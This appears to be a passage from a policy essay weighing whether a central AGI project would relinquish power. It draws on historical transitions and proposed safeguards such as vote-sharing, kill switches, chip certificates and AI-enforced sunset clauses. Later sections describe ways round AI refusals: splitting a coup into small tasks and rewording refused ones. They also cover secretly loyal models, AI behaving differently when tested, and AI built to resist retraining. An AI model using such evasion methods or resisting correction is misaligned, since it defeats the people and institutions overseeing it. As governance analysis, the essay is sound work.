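Bureaucratic quality helped democracies survive. In the model with the most controls, moving from the bottom of the bureaucratic quality scale to the top lowered the yearly risk of breakdown by about 6 percentage points. If the risk fell from 7 to 1 percent, a democracy's chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 23 to 82 percent. Impartial officials also helped democracies deepen, whereas control over territory had no robust effect on either outcome. Some older cause, such as a long legal tradition,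 could have produced both good officials and stable democracy. Still, these findings weaken the case for strong central authority when that case rests mainly on its ability to enforce.

Evidence on economic growth gives the state-first argument little support. *One Road to Riches?* (Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues, 2021) compares Denmark, which built its state first, with Greece, which democratised early, and then runs several kinds of statistical test on countries worldwide. An earlier paper from the project, *Stairways to Denmark*, explains that previous studies had used the wrong comparison. A weak state that democratises should be compared with how it would have done as a weak autocracy, which Sweden's record can't show. Michael Alvarez, who reviewed the book, notes that several countries fit the state-first argument even though no general pattern appears.

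Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022) say in *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* that their results show nothing about civil war or democratic stability, so those results don't answer Mansfield and Snyder's argument.

Democracy may also strengthen the state. *Awakening Leviathan* (Wang and Xu, 2018) measures state capacity with an index of 24 indicators of administration, taxation and coercive power. In slides from 2015, Wang and Xu estimate that democratisation raises the index by only 0.022 after a year. But about 89 percent of a year's capacity carries over into the next, so the gains build up to 0.022/(1 − 0.894), or about 0.21. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or about a sixth with all their controls. They suggest that politicians who expect to lose office one day build institutions that will also restrain their successors, though their evidence for this mechanism is weaker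 than for the effect.

However, Bäck and Hadenius (2008), in *Democracy and State Capacity*, found a J-shaped relationship in which a little more democracy weakens the administration of a very authoritarian state but strengthens that of a state that is already largely democratic. A ruler considering a first concession could cite this as a reason to wait.

Murphy and O'Reilly (2026), in *Sequencing institutional development*, studied which institutions tend to come before others by testing whether past values of one variable help predict another. State capacity helped predict economic freedom, but neither helped predict democracy. Such tests don't show that one variable causes another.

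| Study | Sample | Outcome | Does it favour building the state first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D’Arcy and Nistotskaya | 26 to 66 lasting democracies | Quality of government and public services | Yes |
| Andersen and Doucette | Up to 119 countries, 1789–2015 | Survival and deepening of democracy | Yes for impartial officials, no for control of territory |
| Gjerløw and colleagues | About 180 countries, 1789–2019 | Economic growth | No |
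| Wang and Xu | Up to 174 countries, 1960–2009 | State capacity | No, since democracy seems to increase it |
| Murphy and O'Reilly | 99 countries, 1975–2020 | Economic freedom and democracy | Yes for economic freedom, no for democracy |

The claim that liberalisation will follow strong authority depends most on whether people become able to remove their rulers, because a strong state with free markets can exist for a long time without giving them that power.

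### How often temporary rulers leave

Coup leaders often promise to rule only until they have restored order. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed their leaders durably in power. Between 1991 and 2001, most coups led to competitive elections within five years. The countries that depended most on Western aid changed first, which suggests that donors influenced the shift more than the officers' sincerity did.

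An election also doesn't necessarily remove the people who call it. Thailand's army seized power in 2014 and held an election in 2019, but a Senate it had appointed helped choose the prime minister, and the coup leader kept the job. In Mali, officers who took over in 2020 promised elections for 2022 and later for 2024. In July 2025 the transitional legislature gave their leader a renewable five-year term without an election. By then Russia had replaced France as their main military partner, so Western disapproval did them less harm.

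Elected governments sometimes take exceptional powers too. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An annual risk of 4 percent, for example, would rise to 7 percent. Part of the difference may come from the crises themselves, which can damage a democracy without any decree.

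Emergency rule can also end well. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and from 1940 Winston Churchill's government had sweeping powers over labour and property. Voters removed Churchill within three months of Germany's surrender. But he had depended on Parliament's support throughout the war, and Parliament had brought down his predecessor, Neville Chamberlain, in May 1940.

When an autocracy falls, another often replaces it. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that changes from one autocracy to another made up about half of all regime changes. In the last section's example, a regime with a 5 percent chance of falling each year had an even chance of falling within 14 years. If half of such falls bring in another autocracy, it takes about 27 years to reach an even chance of democracy. Many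 transitions also stop partway. Haggard and Kaufman write in *Democratization During the Third Wave* (2016) that many, perhaps most, of the later transitions in the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s led to competitive authoritarian regimes, which hold elections but tilt them towards the incumbent.

*Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every democratisation since 1800 and concludes that theories in which elites deliberately share power, for example by extending the vote to prevent revolution, may help explain up to about a third of them. Most of the others involved mistakes, such as a ruler calling an election he wrongly expected to win or starting a war he lost. Herd hopes AI will provide secure power with excellent advice, but this would remove a common route to democracy by preventing such mistakes, even as it removed a common cause of bad government.

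### Taiwan

The Kuomintang gained control of most of China in 1928, three years after Sun's death, and began the tutelage he had planned. In 1929 the party gave itself until 1935 to finish. War with Japan and then with the Communists intervened. A new constitution formally ended tutelage in 1947, but the next spring the government suspended important parts of the constitution for as long as the Communist rebellion lasted. After losing the mainland, the party ruled Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Many legislators who had won mainland seats in the late 1940s kept them until 1991 because the government could not hold elections in their constituencies.

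Taiwan's voters first chose their president directly in 1996, 61 years after the original deadline. The danger cited to justify the party's emergency powers had been real, and it had never clearly ended, since the Communists still governed the mainland and still claimed the island. Other pressures must therefore have led the party to give up those powers.

Taiwan's government depended on the United States, which withdrew diplomatic recognition in 1979 but still supplied weapons and bought much of what Taiwan exported. In 1984, gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered the writer Henry Liu in California. The murder angered Congress and made repression riskier for the government.

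The regime also depended on the people it kept out of most top posts. Leaders from the mainland held those posts, but families that had lived on Taiwan before 1945 made up the great majority of the population, ran most of the small exporting firms and supplied most of the army's conscripts.

The ruler's age also mattered. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had in effect inherited the leadership from his father, was seriously ill by the mid-1980s. He ruled out another family successor in 1985, tolerated an illegal new opposition party in 1986 and ended martial law in 1987, six months before he died. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, was born on Taiwan and had powerful enemies inside the party. When students occupied a square in Taipei in 1990 to demand reform, Lee could use their support against those enemies.

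The party also had much less to lose by allowing free elections because it expected to win them, and it held the presidency until 2000.

Taiwan is still the best example for the state-first argument. Its government carried out land reform, educated the population and built a capable administration, and the democracy that followed has been stable. The Communist Party also built a strong state in mainland China, but democracy did not follow. *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, a summary of Gjerløw and colleagues' book, cites China as one of the few countries where autocrats built a functioning state, and says that such autocrats are very reluctant to give up power.

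### Chile and Hayek's transitional dictatorship

Chile had held elections for decades before General Augusto Pinochet and the other commanders overthrew its elected government in 1973, so its people had little need of authoritarian rule to prepare them for democracy. The regime killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people and tortured tens of thousands. It also opened the economy to trade and sold off state companies.

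Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning, visited Chile in 1977 and 1981. He told the newspaper *El Mercurio* in 1981 that he opposed dictatorship as a lasting institution but that a country might need one during a transition. He also said he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism. By liberalism he meant limits on what any government may do, even one with majority support. On this view, a dictator who respects property and contracts can leave people freer than a parliament that recognises no limits, and can prepare the way for a limited democracy.

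That ranking of values is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the dictator would leave. It also requires someone to be able to tell whether he is liberal. In a letter to *The Times* in 1978, Hayek wrote that he had not found a single person in Chile who disagreed that personal freedom was greater under Pinochet than under his predecessor, Salvador Allende. The people most likely to disagree were dead, in prison or in exile, or had good reason not to say so to a guest of the government.

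Pinochet did leave the presidency in 1990, but against his will. The constitution he introduced in 1980 scheduled a vote for 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should govern for another eight years. Promising the vote had risked little while it was years away. But a deep recession in 1982 set off years of protest, the opposition parties united, and the United States, which had welcomed the coup, pressed for a fair vote. In October 1988 Pinochet lost by about 56 percent to 44.

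Pinochet might have overturned the result if he had commanded all the armed forces and the police. But the heads of the navy, the air force and the national police each commanded their own forces and sat on the junta. Pinochet had left the junta in 1981 to govern as president under the new constitution, and another general held the army's seat. The political scientist Robert Barros has argued that the heads of the other services had insisted on rules for the junta partly to protect their services from Pinochet. On the night of the vote, the air force commander told reporters that the opposition had won, and the junta then refused to give Pinochet emergency powers.

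The handover was also partial. Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998, an amnesty he had decreed in 1978 protected many of his subordinates, and the Senate had unelected members until 2006. These protections made it safer for the old rulers to give up power, and the next governments spent 15 years removing the ones that limited democracy. Economic liberalisation came long before political liberalisation, but that doesn't mean it caused it. Across countries, Murphy and O'Reilly find that economic freedom doesn't help predict democracy.

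### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic followed the proposed sequence, and its temporary rulers reliably stepped down. In an emergency, one of the two consuls named a dictator for a particular task, usually on the Senate's advice. Dictators could serve for up to six months, but most left as soon as they had finished the task. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and was home again in about two weeks.

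Almost everything around a Roman dictator gave him reason to step down by the deadline. The consul who declared the emergency normally appointed someone else as dictator. Other magistrates stayed in office, and the Senate controlled the money. The dictator's soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to get back to their land, and his fellow aristocrats expected their own turns at high office. He would live among these people for the rest of his life. To stay in power, he would have had to fight all of them with an army that had no reason to follow him.

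Rome stopped using the traditional dictatorship after 202 BC. By the time Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, generals commanded long-serving soldiers, many of them landless, who relied on their commander to get them farms after the war. Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator with no time limit, to write laws and reorganise the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward.

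Sulla then resigned the dictatorship, in one of the clearest cases of a ruler giving up power that nobody could have taken from him. He was well protected, because most of his leading enemies were dead and he had settled tens of thousands of his veterans around Italy. Within about a decade, other politicians had undone central parts of his constitution, but ambitious men had learned from his example that an army could make its general dictator.

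In 49 BC Julius Caesar faced prosecution if he gave up his command, so he marched on Rome instead. Many rulers stay in power because of a similar fear of leaving office. Caesar's dictatorships grew from 11 days to a year, then ten years, and early in 44 BC to life. He reportedly said that Sulla hadn't known his ABC when he resigned the dictatorship. Senators killed Caesar that March, and a new law abolished the dictatorship, but his heir Augustus defeated all rivals and took most of a dictator's powers without the title. Killing Caesar did not restore the Republic, because whoever inherited his soldiers' loyalty could replace him.

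### What carries over to AI

Most of the handovers in these cases depended on something that advanced AI might weaken.

| Pressure on the ruler | Where it worked | How AI could weaken it | When it would persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign patrons | Taiwan, Chile, coup leaders who relied on aid | A project with a decisive lead needs no protector | Other countries still supply essential chips or equipment |
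| Need for labour and soldiers | Taiwan's exporters and conscripts, Rome's farmers | Machines do the work and the fighting | People still have to maintain the machines |
| Divided elites | Chile's junta, Lee's rivals in Taiwan, the Roman Senate | Every system obeys one person | Several people control separate systems |
| Mortal rulers | Chiang's illness and succession | Medicine slows ageing, or AI enforces a dead ruler's wishes | The AI will take orders from a successor with other plans |
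| The ruler's mistakes | Pinochet's decision to hold a vote he lost | AI advisers forecast such results accurately | The ruler ignores advice he dislikes |

Divided elites may be the pressure most likely to survive, because the technology doesn't determine how many people control the AI. Selectorate theory explains why a ruler would still want to remove that pressure. Taiwan took decades to get from tutelage to a free presidential election, which gave the pressures on its rulers time to build up, whereas an intelligence explosion might remove most of those pressures within a few years.

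Andersen and Doucette's results suggest a further problem, because a central project would be extremely good at control, which did little for democracy in their data. Impartial administration did help, and AI officials could in principle be more impartial than human ones, since they wouldn't need bribes or have relatives to favour. But the leaders would decide what to train them for, and Carothers's objection applies again, because officials who treat everyone equally threaten a ruler who wants special treatment.

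There are also reasons to expect better results than history suggests. A central project in an established democracy would already have courts, elections and an independent press around it, so it would resemble Churchill's Britain more than China in 1928. Great wealth could make leaving office more comfortable than it was for Pinochet. The harms discussed in the state-first debate, such as coups, civil wars and slow growth, are also much smaller than the extinction that supporters of a central project fear.

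Taiwan and Chile also come up in arguments like this because they ended in democracy. Fidel Castro made a similar promise in 1959 under the slogan "revolution first, elections later", but Cuba held no multi-party election in the 57 years before his death. A fair count has to include cases like Cuba. However, an observer in 1975 would have counted Taiwan as a broken promise too, and some regimes that look like failures now may still liberalise. Taiwan liberalised after its ruler had grown old and its protector, the United States, had withdrawn diplomatic recognition. There is much less reason to expect the same from a regime that needs no protector and can outlast its founder.

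## Rules that could bind a central project in advance

The founders of a central project could bind it most easily at the start, while they still need one another's money, chips and engineers. Once the project is powerful, the rules will usually hold only if an outsider can detect a breach in time and withhold something the project still needs.

### A coalition of democracies with a deadline

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a coalition of democracies with nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) host essential parts of the chip industry.

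Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The resulting monopoly would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion, when it could have AI systems do safety research. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, because Forethought expects people to design a much better world government after more thought and with AI's help. Countries' votes would be weighted, because if every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The weights would be fixed so that a country couldn't gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, though Forethought admits that they could become very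 disproportionate later.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Later members could buy 23 percent, and the last 10 percent would be for all countries in good standing. Votes would be proportional to shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as changing the treaty or limiting what the AI's constitution may contain, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them, including a decision to enforce the treaty against itself.

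The United States might be able to pass major decisions alone. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States' 52 percent would give it two-thirds of the votes once companies had bought 12 percent of the project (52/78). Forethought's outline also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out.

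The other members could resist New Zealand if it became authoritarian, but they would find it much harder to resist the country with 52 percent of the votes.

Physical safeguards would protect the allies better. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights. Under one such scheme, anyone with any six of the nine parts could recover the weights, but someone with only five would learn nothing about them.

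These measures have gaps. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so its operators could try to keep a copy. A government that had decided to break the treaty could send soldiers to guard the switches on its own territory. Forethought suspects that the United States would reject the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. But if allies destroyed their chips in protest, the United States would have the only working ones.

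Countries outside the coalition would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and promises that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought intends these benefits to give them less reason to steal the weights or bomb the project. But coalition members would vote on which countries were in good standing, and so could withdraw the benefits. The promise about sovereignty is also hard to make credible, because outsiders could do little if the project broke it.

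Forethought has become more hesitant about a central project. It now thinks it's more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. It also worries about bureaucracy, and thinks well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less than a central project would.

### Intelsat

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. It is one of the few cases in which a dominant state accepted temporary control of an important technology and then gave much of it up.

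In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries agreed on interim terms for a global satellite system, in a treaty that the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Votes depended on expected use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because new members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would have diluted a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent. An initial share of 61 percent would fit the 50.5 percent minimum.

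On 14 kinds of decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
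|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61%, never less than half | At most 40% |
| Manager | Comsat, a private American company | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat itself |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review |

The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have made that harder. It also needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies.

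The promise to renegotiate was mainly a concession to the Europeans, who expected to be in a stronger position later. American negotiators also expected Europe's position to improve, so they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They cared most about the early decisions, especially which type of satellite to use, and were willing to give up later influence in order to control them.

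Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the final stage of the Intelsat renegotiation, described the talks in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). President Nixon had expected them to end within a year, but they took 27 months. According to Washburn, Comsat's managers saw that Intelsat had to change, because it already had 69 members and more were joining, and they expected the American share of traffic to fall in any case. Comsat's chairman, James McCormick, seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

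The United States could have prevented the change. The interim terms were supposed to be replaced by January 1, 1970, but they had no expiry date and stayed in force until new ones took effect three years after that target. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the new terms needed the approval of two-thirds of the old members, who together had to hold two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half of the shares, so the interim terms would have continued indefinitely if it had refused to sign.

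Forethought's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because it sets a deadline but does not specify what happens if the members fail to agree. A stronger clause would end the project's authority to train and run models on that date unless two-thirds of the members other than the United States approved new terms. The United States would then need a deal to keep the project running.

Intelsat's rule on regional systems was even weaker. The United States had wanted one global system but gave way to the Europeans. Under the US State Department's strict reading of the compromise, anyone who wanted a regional system would have to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly that it would not cause significant economic harm. But the negotiators had agreed that the assembly's findings would only be recommendations. By 1985, American regulators had approved private satellite systems that would compete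 with Intelsat. Washburn said the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat objected, because the treaty included no sanctions.

The United States kept its promise about votes when its dominance was already fading, and it could ignore a rule that nobody could enforce. But the leader of an AI project might expect its dominance to grow. If capability doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in the five years before new terms were due. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

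### Allies with no vote but a right to leave

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. He doubts that the United States would accept a system where others could outvote it. Under his proposal, the American government would make the decisions, and allies would give their views and could withdraw. His main comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, whose partners pay part of the cost and get different levels of access. That programme also became notorious for delays and overspending.

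Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate.

The threat to withdraw is strongest before the project has the chips it needs. The Netherlands could refuse to sell machines for making advanced chips, and Taiwan could refuse to make the chips, but neither could take back chips already in an American data centre. East Asian allies also depend on the United States for defence against China. Belfield thinks a rival project among allies could give them leverage, but considers it a second-best option for them.

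A country that contributes to a central project may get little in return, as Britain's experience of the Manhattan Project shows. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but got no access to the bomb after the war. In September 1944, Winston Churchill had obtained a secret promise from President Roosevelt that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Congress did not know about the promise, and in 1946 it passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. A leader who intends to keep a promise may be unable to bind the legislature or the next president.

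Hardware could make withdrawal more effective. Belfield describes chips that work only while they receive fresh certificates from another party, and chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it. He proposes these mainly to prevent smuggling, but they could also restrain the project. If Japan and the Netherlands each had to renew the certificates every month, they could stop the project without sending anyone to a data centre.

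These features need more research, and manufacturers would have to build them into the chips from the start. A project with superintelligence might learn to bypass them or make chips without them, which would end the allies' power.

### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations an American offer to give up the US monopoly on the atomic bomb, in a speech reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than anyone who tried to cheat. Its plants would be in many countries.

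The Baruch Plan would have created a literal central project. Baruch thought that a country that seized one of its nuclear plants could make a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to be quick and no great power could be allowed to veto it.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should move first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first, arguing that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. An account held by the National Library of New Zealand records another objection, that the United States could always count on a majority of votes and so would dominate the new authority. Forethought's plan would openly give the United States that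 majority.

On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). But the plan needed Soviet cooperation, and the Soviet Union never accepted it. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the US-Soviet negotiations over international control of nuclear weapons failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The two countries distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from the talks. By mid-1946, the American government had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. A single case can't show that such agreements always fail, and Zaidi and Dafoe also find that officials seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

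Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, which sensibly limits how much a monopoly's holder can lose if others cheat. If the monopoly is worth 100 and the holder gives it up in ten equal steps, the holder risks only 10 at a time. But this works only if each step is visible and the holder can stop when others cheat. Staging also gives the weaker side little protection, since the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to inspectors while the United States still had bombs.

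AI makes some of this harder. Inspectors can count bombs or measure plutonium, but a project that hands over its model weights can't easily prove that it has kept no copy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are less useful to a country once it has enough to retaliate after any attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit of this kind. The leader would be giving up an advantage that might still be growing.

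### Limits on the project's business

Shared control affects who gives the orders. Another approach is to reduce what the project may do, whoever is in charge of it.

One proposal would let the project train models but leave their sale and use to other companies. Intelsat had a partly similar structure, in which it owned the satellites while its members owned the ground stations and dealt with customers. Competition among those companies would keep prices down, and the project would have less money and fewer direct ties to armies and government departments.

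American railways show how a company can escape a rule that separates its businesses. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced, mainly to stop them from favouring their own coal mines. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still own shares in the company that produced the coal.

AI also has a difficulty that railways did not. Developers now run models to train them and use AI agents to do research, so the trainer has to be a very heavy user of its own product. An intelligence explosion would happen entirely on the training side of the split, so the rule would have to limit internal use as well. Only people with access to the project's computers could check that.

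Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and allied governments would be better able to notice an abuse of power if they had access to the same AI as the project. They could use it to examine laws, budgets and the project's own conduct. If capability doubled every month and they got access three months late, the project's AI would be eight times as capable as theirs. With a two-week delay, it would be about 1.4 times as capable. These institutions would also need enough computing power, because a court running one copy of a model could not keep up with a project running a million.

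Access could also make these institutions more dependent on the project. If a model were secretly loyal to the project's leaders, every court that used it would get biased advice. Some of the institutions would therefore need AI from another developer, but a true central project would have eliminated the other developers.

Auditors can provide warning, but others have to act on it. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning and almost four years to respond, but they did not prevent the test. Auditors of an AI project might give governments a few weeks' warning. The auditors would need access to training data, code and records of internal use, the right to publish their findings, and an employer other than the project. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires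 its own external auditor.

A ban on political spending would make it harder for the project to buy changes to the other rules. AI companies and their backers already spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, and by then investors and executives including OpenAI's president had put more than $100 million behind a rival group.

The United States has tried such a ban. A 1935 law prohibited the holding companies that controlled much of the country's electricity and gas supply from contributing to political candidates, until Congress repealed it in 2005. Companies with federal contracts still can't contribute to federal candidates, though their employees can do so personally. A ban on spending would also not cover cheaper kinds of influence, such as a widely used model that subtly favours one party. Outsiders could test a public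 model for such bias but would struggle to find out how the project used its private models.

### Rules inside the AI

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it could also refuse to do it. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Under it, Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that past power grabs have needed. Claude must never help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and people are acting openly.

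The constitution also asks Claude to accept human oversight. If Claude had strong evidence of extreme misconduct by Anthropic's official processes, it should stop helping, but it should not lie, sabotage anything or resist retraining. This is sensible, because an AI that fights its developer whenever it suspects wrongdoing would be dangerous if it were mistaken. But a company planning a coup could then retrain the model without the rule. Anthropic can also change the constitution, which it says does not fully apply to some specialised models.

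OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Instructions given during use, whether by customers or by OpenAI, cannot override the highest rules, but OpenAI writes those rules and can revise them. The company also commits to keeping humanity in control of AI and to preventing the use of its models for mass surveillance or for undermining participation in civic life. It instructs its models not to enforce the law or report wrongdoing on their own initiative. The models may therefore decline to help with a coup, but are not supposed to try to stop one.

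Even a model that follows such rules may not recognise a coup when it is given only a small part of the work. Suppose a plan needs 20 tasks, and for each one the model has an independent 10 percent chance of recognising its purpose and refusing. The chance of at least one refusal is 88 percent. But copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, so the real chance could be much lower. The planners could also reword a refused task and try again, which would be risky with human officers because they might tell others about the request.

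When a company publishes these rules, outsiders know what to test for in the models they can use. They can't tell whether an unreleased model follows the same rules. Unless auditors can examine how the company trained a model, the company could also publish a rule against power grabs and still give the model a secret loyalty.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law, especially when they work for a government. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which do whatever their users want, legal or not. A company could not rewrite this standard by itself, because legislatures would still make the law and courts would still interpret it. The state could also require proof that an agent follows the law before officials may use it.

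Rules requiring an AI to refuse illegal orders would help against a president who ordered an automated army to ignore an election, but less against one who changed the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it, after the police had arrested many opposition members and armed Nazis had surrounded the chamber. An AI that followed the letter of the new law would have obeyed him, while one that considered the intimidation would have had to decide for itself whether the law was valid. The appeals court in Anthropic's case treated trained-in refusals as manipulation, so a government could also try to use the law to have such rules removed.

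### An end date that AI enforces

AI might also solve the commitment problem more directly, by enforcing a leader's promise after he has changed his mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. An institution's founders would store the goals in AI systems that understand them, keep many copies in different places, and use error correction to repair any that change. If a dispute arose, the institution could restart an original copy and ask how it would interpret the goals. An institution like this might never drift from its purpose if it had enough power to defend itself.

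The goals could include a sunset clause, under which a central authority loses its powers on a fixed date. From that date, the project's AI systems would refuse its leaders' orders and take instructions from an elected body.

Enforcement would not have to be perfect. In the earlier example, a ruler with automated forces valued breaking his promise at 98 and keeping it at 75. If there were also an independent 30 percent chance that his AI would carry out the clause against him, breaking the promise would be worth 98 × 0.7, or about 69, so he would step down.

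The most obvious way around the clause is to change the AI before the date arrives, so the clause has to apply from the first day to any attempt to retrain or replace the AI without outside consent. This conflicts with the usual advice, which Anthropic's constitution follows, to keep AI systems correctable. A compromise would be to allow corrections approved by both the project and several independent institutions. But their approval would no longer be a safeguard if the project later gained control of those institutions.

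If the trigger for handing over power is "when the danger has passed", the leaders would decide when that is. A calendar date would avoid this, but an AI in a sealed data centre knows the date only from what people tell it, so it would need independent sources of the time. The AI also has to know who should receive power, and "the elected parliament" may be ambiguous by then if the leaders have created a second one.

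A fixed date could also arrive in the middle of a real emergency. The founders could allow an extension if people outside the project approve it, preferably by a larger majority each time. Otherwise the leaders could keep extending their powers, as Taiwan's rulers did for decades.

Nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably follow instructions to hand over power on a set final day. Auditors could simulate that day and see whether the AI hands over power, but it might recognise the test and behave differently on the actual day. A method that did work could equally well make the AI enforce a clause that made the leaders' rule permanent. Other countries would therefore have to see and approve the instructions before anyone switched the system on.

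| Rule | Who can change it | Who could check it | What could stop the project from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition votes and a deadline | Members with two-thirds of the votes, so never without the United States | Member governments | Loss of allied chips, money and staff |
| Kill switches and chip certificates | The founders together | Engineers from each founding country | Allies can stop the machines until the project replaces them |
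| Limits on sales and political spending | The legislature | Courts, competitors and journalists | Fines and lawsuits, as long as the courts can enforce them |
| Equal access for other institutions | The legislature or treaty members | Auditors who can see the internal models | Institutions with equally good AI may notice and object |
| A company's published rules for its AI | The company | Outsiders for released models, insiders for the rest | The AI refuses until the company retrains it |
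| Law-following AI | Legislatures and courts | Auditors with access to the training | The AI refuses until someone changes the law or the AI |
| A sunset clause that AI enforces | The project and independent institutions together | Auditors, before the system starts | The AI changes sides on the date |

Several of these safeguards would be stronger together. For example, a company could retrain its AI to ignore the law, but that would be harder if a large training run needed certificates from three governments.

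### Slower progress with several developers

If the main reason for a central project is to gain time for safety, several developers might gain that time by agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

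The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

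If every developer halves its speed, the ratios between them stay the same, and everyone has twice as long to prepare for each doubling. A developer that slows down alone has a worse choice, because it gives up some of its lead. If it is seven months ahead and stops for six, its lead falls to one month.

The agreement would tempt each developer to cheat. Suppose two equal developers normally double their capability every four months and agree to slow this to every eight. If one secretly keeps its old speed, it will be 2.8 times as capable as the other after a year. That is a large advantage but probably not a decisive one, so evaluators would have some time to notice. If the normal doubling time were one month, the cheater would be twice as capable after two months and 64 times as capable after a year, so evaluators would have to raise the alarm within weeks.

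Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that outside testers miss, such as unreleased models and the start of a large training run. However, a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. A law could prevent this by giving evaluators a right of entry and making a regulator their employer. Coordination between companies would probably need a law as well, because American antitrust rules generally forbid competitors from agreeing to produce less.

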